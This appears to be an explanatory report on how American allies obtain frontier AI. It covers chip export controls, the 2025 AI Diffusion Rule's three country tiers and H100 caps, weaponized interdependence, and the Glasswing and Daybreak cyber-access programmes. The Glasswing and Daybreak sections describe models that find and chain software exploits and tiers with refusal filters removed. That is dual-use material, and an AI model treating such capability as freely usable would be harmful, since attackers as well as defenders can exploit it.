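# How allied states get access to frontier AI systems, and what dependence on one supplier risks

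## What allied access to frontier AI consists of, and who can withdraw it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are the best-known American examples. They write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, find security flaws in other people's programs. A few firms in the United States and China make nearly all of them, so Britain, France, Japan and other American allies depend for this technology on companies that answer to a foreign government. Allied access means which models an ally's ministries, firms and researchers may use, by what route, and with whose permission. The hub is the state whose law binds a developer and which can therefore decide who else uses that developer's models. For American allies, this is nearly always the United States.

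Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), computer scientists at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, because a state whose adversaries attack with the best models needs comparable ones to defend itself. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from basic security failings.

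### Chips, weights and hosted access

A working AI service needs specialised chips and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A user can hold both, or can use a supplier's over the internet, which is called hosted access. An ally may therefore receive chips, weights or hosted access, and a foreign government can withdraw some of these far more easily than others.

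Chips are the part of this access that an ally would lose most slowly. The American firm Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the US Commerce Department can stop further sales by requiring an export licence and then refusing to grant one. Chips already in the ally's data centres would keep working, but the ally would lose replacements, support and the next generation of hardware, and would feel the loss over years. It would struggle to buy elsewhere. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

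A model's weights are files, and nobody can recall a file from someone else's server. When a developer publishes them, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone with enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. The supplier country can still press developers to stop publishing new weights, in which case an ally would keep a working model that falls further behind newer ones. Licences can also forbid particular uses. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama's licence prohibits most military applications. The leading American firms do not publish the weights of their best models. In January 2025 the US government placed such closed weights under export control for the first time, but it withdrew the rule four months later.

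The remaining kind of access is hosted access, which is how most people use the leading models. The supplier runs the model on its own computers and sends only the answer to the user. Woodward and Rogoyski note that an administrative order can end this access at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. When the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, its letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). After a cut-off, the ally keeps its own data, the answers it has received, and any software it built around the now unavailable model.

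A supplier can also withdraw service for its own reasons. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite network without any order from Washington (Chavez, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, 2026). Withdrawal can be partial. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) describes a possible regime in which countries receive different versions of the same American system, so an ally would keep its access but lose the strongest capabilities.

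American cloud companies sell partial protection against a cut-off as "sovereign cloud". EU residents operate Amazon's European version. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Google offers a cloud that can run with no connection to outside networks. Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but cannot stop it, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

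| What the ally receives | Who can cut it off | How fast | What the ally keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The hub, by refusing licences; the maker, by declining to sell | Slowly: new deliveries and support stop first | Installed hardware, which ages |
| Model weights | Nobody, for a copy already held; the hub or the developer, for later versions | At the next release | A working model, if it has the chips to run it |
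| Hosted access | The hub, by order; the developer or cloud company, by its own decision | Within hours | Its own data, past answers and the surrounding software |

### Who uses restricted models

The layers describe what allies receive, but developers and governments also treat some users differently from others. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, separates users into three groups.

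Governments want to examine models, ideally before public release. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview that gives the American government access to models above a classified threshold before any other partner. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but its powers are set out in a published statute. RUSI treats this contrast as the central issue, because allied governments can read the European criteria but not the American ones.

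Independent evaluators, who test whether a model is safe and secure, often need deeper access than a paying customer gets, but there is no agreement on how much. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Network defenders use AI models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AI developers give them access through company programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Some security researchers complain that they do not understand what kind of access they have received.

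An arrangement that helps one of these groups may not help the others. For example, a government laboratory can test a model before release while the country's hospitals and power companies have no right to use it afterwards. RUSI therefore warns that "trusted partner" and "preview access" do not describe levels of access, and can be political labels used in place of technical ones. Ordinary businesses, which buy hosted access on commercial terms, belong to none of the three groups and have the weakest claim to special treatment.

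### Hub-and-spoke, club, joint ownership

States can organise access in several ways, and the choice determines whether an ally has any say in its withdrawal.

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the hub makes a separate agreement with each partner, as the United States has done with the United Arab Emirates. Their agreement grew out of a 2024 deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, to which the two governments later added security standards, audits and joint oversight. The Emirates have a promise of continued access to American chips in return for keeping to the security terms. Chavez observes that this promise, which officials have called "ironclad", is not a law. The agreement includes no other American partners and no common body in which the Emirates could outvote the United States or appeal against its decisions.

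A club has common rules that bind every member. The usual example is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their restrictions on selling technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which still exists, were built to keep things from outsiders. A frontier AI club meant to reassure allies would instead need a rule limiting what its strongest member could withhold from the rest.

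Joint ownership goes further, because the members pay for the developer and run it together. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a frontier developer that several middle-sized powers would own. An owner with a vote and a share of the hardware is harder to cut off than a customer. But the protection also depends on the supply chain, since a jointly owned laboratory that bought all its chips from Nvidia would still need American export licences.

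### Two suppliers, one jurisdiction

An allied state can depend on a single firm or on a single country's firms. A ministry that uses only Anthropic's models takes the commercial risk that the firm could fail, raise its prices or drop the ministry as a customer. Adding a contract with OpenAI removes much of that risk, but the US government could still cut off access to both, because both companies are American and subject to the same export controls and sanctions.

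Some evidence suggests that Washington's interest extends beyond Anthropic. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) mentions reports that the government was also intervening in the release of OpenAI's latest models, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. These accounts are second-hand, but the legal point does not depend on them, because the Commerce Department's authority covers exporters in general.

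A loss of access is correlated when one cause cuts off many users at once, and a backup that fails along with the original is of little use. Government action could cause such a loss, but so could a collapse of investor confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading laboratories as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings, so a collapse could hit several American suppliers together.

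Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" projects at home. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Washington think tank CNAS published in April 2026 and updated in August, tracks 185 of them. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That is true, but the shift has some value because a supplier can cut off a hosted model in an afternoon, while a country running openly published weights on its own chips would take years to feel the effects of a cutoff.

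### How concentrated the supply is

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The 2026 CNAS index puts the combined American and Chinese share at 90%. Both sources rely on the same Epoch AI data on large clusters of AI chips, so their figures don't independently confirm each other. Epoch AI's breakdown for May 2025 was 74.5% for the United States, 14.1% for China, 4.8% for the European Union, 1.8% for Norway and 1.4% for Japan.

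The dataset covered only 10–20% of all AI computing capacity, and Epoch warns that any country's true share could easily differ from the reported figure by five percentage points or more. An error of that size would leave the United States in the lead, but it could double the European Union's share or reduce it to zero. The figures are also more than a year old, and global capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

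Sorting data centres by location understates American reach. A data centre in Ireland that Microsoft owns counts as European, yet Microsoft has to obey American orders there. A later dataset from Epoch AI sorts chips by owner instead. In it, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

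CNAS found that American and Chinese companies had developed virtually all of the top-ranked AI models on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The gap between the two countries is small. The Next Web (2026) reported that on a similar ranking in March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. An ally looking for a supplier outside American jurisdiction could therefore find models that are nearly as good, but mostly from China, which has its own export controls and could tighten them too.

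The United States also depends on a partner's factories for the chips that underpin its position in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

### Weaponized interdependence

The standard account of how a state turns such a position into power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It starts from the observation that global networks tend to centralise. Newcomers join where others already are, costs fall with scale, and eventually most traffic runs through a few hubs that no single user can do without. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and states later discover that they can use them to exert power.

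"Weaponized Interdependence", by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, has as one of its two main cases SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can limit or penalise other parties' use of it, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through the hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. To gain these powers, the state needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders.

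For a hosted model, the chokepoint effect is the power to make a supplier cut off certain users. It can be used against every foreign user at once, as it was in June 2026, or against a single person. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him, which Chavez treats as an example of the same power.

Hosted access creates the panopticon effect because the user has to send the supplier whatever the model reads. For a network defender, that can include the source code of a critical system and a list of its weaknesses. Under the CLOUD Act, the US government can compel American providers to hand over data they control abroad. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can compel them to help secretly with surveillance of foreigners outside the country. Encryption protects stored files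 if only the customer holds the key. It helps much less while a model is working, because the model must process readable text, and Chavez considers newer techniques for shielding data during processing an incomplete solution. An ally that runs published weights on its own machines sends the supplier nothing and largely avoids this problem.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay, whereas a ministry that changes models mainly has to redo the integration work, provided that an equally good model exists elsewhere. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Frontier AI is centralised because training is extremely expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, which favours a few large sellers. The American chokepoint therefore depends on the American lead and would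 weaken if suppliers in other jurisdictions caught up.

The second condition has changed since 2019, when Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could watch internet traffic without its allies' consent but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off from the network. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to do something similar with two hosted models. An article in War on the Rocks noted that year that it is unsettled whether the law covers a foreigner's use of a model running on American soil, but Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide.

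Allies also have less leverage here than they had in finance, because none has jurisdiction over Anthropic or OpenAI comparable to Europe's over SWIFT. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and Farrell and Newman found that the United States could use both effects through SWIFT only with its allies' agreement. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was drawing on SWIFT's data, European governments obtained limits on the programme and oversight of each request.

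## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its three tiers of countries

The United States first tried to set general terms for access to advanced AI, including for allies, in the last week of the Biden administration. On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented, and it gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The numbers in the rule still show how an American government would rank its partners.

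The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the rule would keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving "secure and responsible" foreign organisations access to the best models and chips. In the same release, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

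BIS justified the rule by arguing that every export of a frontier model, or of the chips to train one, adds some risk of theft or diversion to an adversary, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. It cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. But it accepted that American developers needed customers and data centres abroad, so it chose to control the physical location of large clusters of chips and of the weights of the strongest closed models.

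The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a Polish or Indian company could keep using an American model over the internet. According to the regulatory clauses in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy, approved data centres could also offer such access, unless the US government imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

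### The three groups

The first group consisted of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests. It published no country-by-country assessment with the list, and the regulatory text contains no procedure for other states to apply to join.

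The most restricted group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists them all, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and Zimbabwe, and calls the three groups tiers. The middle group contained every country not in the other two, including 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 of the 32 members of NATO, among them Poland and the three Baltic states. Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and India were also in the middle group.

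| | 18 close allies | Middle group | Embargoed countries and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large orders of chips | No licence needed, after a one-time certification | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused | Licences normally refused |
| Weights of the strongest closed models | No licence needed, if storage is secure | Licences normally refused to local organisations | Licences normally refused |
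| Approval for data-centre companies | One approval for most of the world | One approval per country | None |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | No new restriction | No new restriction |

Access depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A company with a Polish parent could not use the exemption for allies when building a data centre in Frankfurt, but a French company could keep controlled weights in its own data centre in Warsaw.

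To use the exemption, called License Exception AIA, allied buyers also had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the strongest closed models. Allies therefore got nearly unrestricted access in return for helping the United States enforce its export controls on everyone else.

### The control on model weights

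BIS added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to its list of controlled items to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. It used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded any closed model less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that no one would have cause to steal the weaker model. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. Users could also adapt an open model without making it subject to the controls, provided the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

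US export law also applied to the weights of a closed model above the threshold if a foreign developer trained it on chips subject to American controls. A French developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips could have installed the weights on its own secure servers in Warsaw, but it would have needed an American licence to give them to a Polish bank. BIS would normally have refused that licence, even though the developer and the bank were both in the European Union and no American company was party to the deal.

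### The national cap, counted in H100s

The rule set its limits on chips in "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 989 × 16, or 15,824.

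Each middle-group country could receive 790,000,000 TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS evidently counted in H100s, because every entry in its quarterly table of allowances for approved companies is an exact multiple of 15,825, the value for one H100. The limits are therefore easy to convert into numbers of chips.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
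|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National cap after assurances to Washington | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

One operator running 50,000 H100s in a single cluster at 40% of peak speed could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. But in practice, a country's universities, companies and ministries would have shared the chips. BIS meant the cap to allow work on any model "short of the frontier".

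xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis already had about 100,000 H100s in 2024, twice the 50,000 cap for a middle-group country. BIS set company allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so its 2027 figure implies that it expected frontier developers to be using clusters of around 320,000 H100s in 2026. A middle-group country's cap for all three years would have been less than a sixth of one such cluster. The cap was the same for every country in the group, including India and Malta.

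### Exceptions and approved companies

Many chips did not count towards the cap. License Exception LPP let a buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Another exception, ACM, let private companies in most countries receive chips to develop, make or store them, but not to train models. A government could also get its national cap raised, to as much as double, by giving Washington security assurances.

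The largest route around the cap was approval as a "validated end user", a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that an approved company's chips would not have counted against its host country's cap. Companies from the middle group could apply for national approval, one country at a time. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, so three could together have installed 960,000 H100s there by 2027.

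Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal approval, which covered data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Poland, which was more than Poland's national cap.

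These terms made it easiest for a middle-group ally to get large amounts of computing power by hosting a foreign company. Local companies could compete only if they passed a demanding review. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest American standard for civilian government cloud services, and could have no windows in their server areas. Operators had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains and report their stock of controlled chips twice a year. Holders of national approval also had to give BIS lists of their customers. Washington would have learned from these lists who was renting large clusters in each country, a modest version of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described.

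The rule would have given American officials several ways to withdraw access. Ordinary chip licences lasted only a year. Commerce was to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and the rule set no allocations beyond 2027. National approval depended on an arrangement between the United States and the recipient country. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval and could also stop universally approved companies from operating in that country.

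### Objections and replies

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all member states should be able to buy American chips without limits. Dividing member states between tiers was awkward for the single market. Goods normally move between Germany and Poland without customs checks, but under the rule a shipment of advanced chips from one to the other was a re-export that could need an American licence.

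BIS could answer objections about quantity, since approved companies could have supplied Poland with far more than 50,000 chips. It was less able to defend the ranking itself, because it had not published its assessments. Polish officials could not tell whether their country had failed on export enforcement, its technology sector or something else, or what to fix.

Governments outside Europe had similar reasons for concern. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the three groups as "new hierarchies of access". In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) observes that earlier controls had targeted China and a few other countries. The new framework also governed how many chips other countries could import, where they could use them and how they had to guard them. Allies in the middle group that had never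 been targets of American chip controls now had quotas.

Nvidia, whose sales the caps would have limited, opposed the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration in February 2025 to keep the security standards but drop the caps. He argued that customers who could not rely on American supply would turn to China. Huawei's small output weakens this argument in the short term, because China could not have replaced many American chips. The argument is stronger in the long term, because a government planning data centres for the 2030s would have had no American chip allocation to rely on.

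BIS published the allowances for three years ahead to give industry some predictability, and it expected the caps to push companies towards the security standards required for approval. The rule was never put into practice, so it is unknown whether the caps would have had that effect. The Federal Register lists 67 public comments on the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### What the rescission of May 2025 changed

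On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the end of the framework. The department echoed several of the objections, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

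Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that, after its press release, BIS still had to publish a formal notice to repeal the rule, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, written after a change to the China rules in January 2026, noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule.

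In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the May announcement was a "rule" that the Congressional Review Act would have required Commerce to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have been left to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Non-enforcement removed the caps for allies in practice, but an official's instruction not to enforce them is easier to reverse than a repeal.

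The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the Commerce Department the legal power to issue the rule, still lets it control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so the department could write another general rule on chips or weights. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 also stayed in force. They applied to China and a wider set of countries that Washington considered risky, including the Gulf states, but not to Poland or Portugal. Rescinding the rule therefore let most European countries in the middle tier buy chips without a licence again, while Gulf buyers still needed one.

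Commerce also kept its "catch-all" controls, in Part 744 of the export regulations, which can require a licence based on who will use an item or what they will use it for. These controls do not depend on a list of countries or a computing threshold. Reed Smith reports that the new policy of May 2025 emphasised them for chips used to train AI models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists two further documents from the same day, one on preventing the diversion of chips and one on the legal risks of dealing in advanced Chinese chips. Commerce also kept the power to impose licence requirements on a single company by letter, and in June 2026 it used a letter to Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models.

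### Chip rules after the rescission

The administration promised to replace the rule, and Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS was working on a replacement when it announced the rescission. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes several possible forms, including a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers, controls aimed at places where smuggling was common, and agreements with individual governments. Washington soon pursued such agreements with the Gulf states.

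Under the main new chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2026 began reviewing exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower capability case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chips, that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. Baker McKenzie links the change to a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which carried out President Trump's plan to take a quarter of the revenue.

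The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it has the same TPP. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have refused an ordinary Polish buyer's application for more chips of this class once Poland had used up its cap, but a year later it was prepared to consider applications to sell them to China.

BIS came close to replacing the Diffusion Rule in early 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reports that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February. The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issuing a more streamlined framework for American AI technology abroad, which suggests that BIS meant to keep some of the original text. BIS withdrew the rule on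 13 March, before the public had seen which parts it would keep.

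## Project Glasswing and other access lists run by companies

When BIS withdrew its draft rule in March 2026, the United States had no general rule on which allies could use its best hosted models. Less than four weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale, and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI was already running a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for more users. In both programmes, an American company decides which foreign ministries, banks and power companies may use a restricted model.

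### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

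Attackers as well as defenders can use a model that finds security flaws. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would block attacks without blocking repair work. It planned to develop them on a less dangerous model and, in the meantime, to give only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to present the model this way. RUSI notes that some observers saw the release as a publicity stunt, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets both companies earn money from their riskiest models while they consider going public. The danger was real, though. Anthropic says the maintainers of all three programs have since patched the flaws it described.

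### The first members

The 11 launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement. The only recipient outside the United States was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, according to the Slovak news site Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

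Members could scan their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points. They received hosted access through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic expected members to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

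Large American companies got Mythos Preview before some of the US government's own cyber defenders. CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, obtained full access only in June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The extension to 150 more organisations

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the roughly 50 initial partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

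Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large software suppliers over national operators. A company that supplies electricity only to Portugal, a country of about 11 million people, would struggle to make a comparable claim, even if Portugal badly needed it protected.

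A country can still benefit from a list that includes none of its organisations. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lisbon receives the patch with everyone else. But nobody outside the hospital will look for errors in software that it wrote or configured itself. To find them, the hospital needs its own access to the model or a contractor that has access.

Outsiders cannot easily check who belongs to Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members. BIS had published the countries in each tier of the Diffusion Rule, but a government left out of Glasswing could not see which of its neighbours were members. Press reports were unreliable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)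 repeated a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, but ENISA had only been offered it and waited another three months for the model.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who proved their identity through an automated check met fewer refusals when they asked a model for help with security work. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs.

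OpenAI's programme was broader than Glasswing, but its best-known members were also American. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named 17 companies, all from the United States, eight of them banks or asset managers. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI also gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to evaluate.

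In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity programme, and in August it divided access into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 2% for Blue users and 1.5% for ordinary customers.

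Most of that gap comes from differences in what the models refuse to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the general model on some skill tests and worse on others, including one that required finding flaws and reporting them clearly. A defender outside the Red tier therefore has a model of similar ability that will refuse much of the work.

By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water companies and community banks. OpenAI wanted them to use the subsidised access within six months. It gave priority to defenders in the United States, who could apply at once, with partner countries to follow "in the coming weeks".

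### The European Union's negotiations for Mythos

European officials started asking for access to Mythos soon after the April launch. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*, reported that finance officials were pressing Anthropic to admit European organisations because they feared those organisations would fall behind American competitors in preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

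OpenAI moved faster, announcing a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May and offering the European Union access by 11 May. Quartz (2026) reported that the offer covered businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office. The European Commission said its talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* lists Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and Telefónica among the companies that already had GPT-5.5.

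TechRepublic took British test results to mean that GPT-5.5 would protect European institutions as well as Mythos could. The Commission still kept negotiating for Mythos. It had told reporters that access would help it follow a model's deployment and address security concerns. An authority that wants to know what Mythos can do has to test that model, even though a bank could defend itself with another good one.

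Anthropic made its offer in late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, and proposed ENISA as the recipient. It may have chosen ENISA because the agency does not supervise AI developers. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the terms were not yet settled. Info.sk reported that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

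On 12 June, the US Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, complicating the Commission's talks with Anthropic. After the department lifted the controls at the end of the month, the Commission said that it hoped to intensify the talks and that it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, attributes the delay partly to disputes over the type and scope of access. Anthropic withheld the newer Mythos 5.1 from both ENISA and British testers. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that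 ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time.

The Commission had an alternative in June because it had dealt with two companies, and the order covered only one of them. This gave it little protection, because OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the US government's request.

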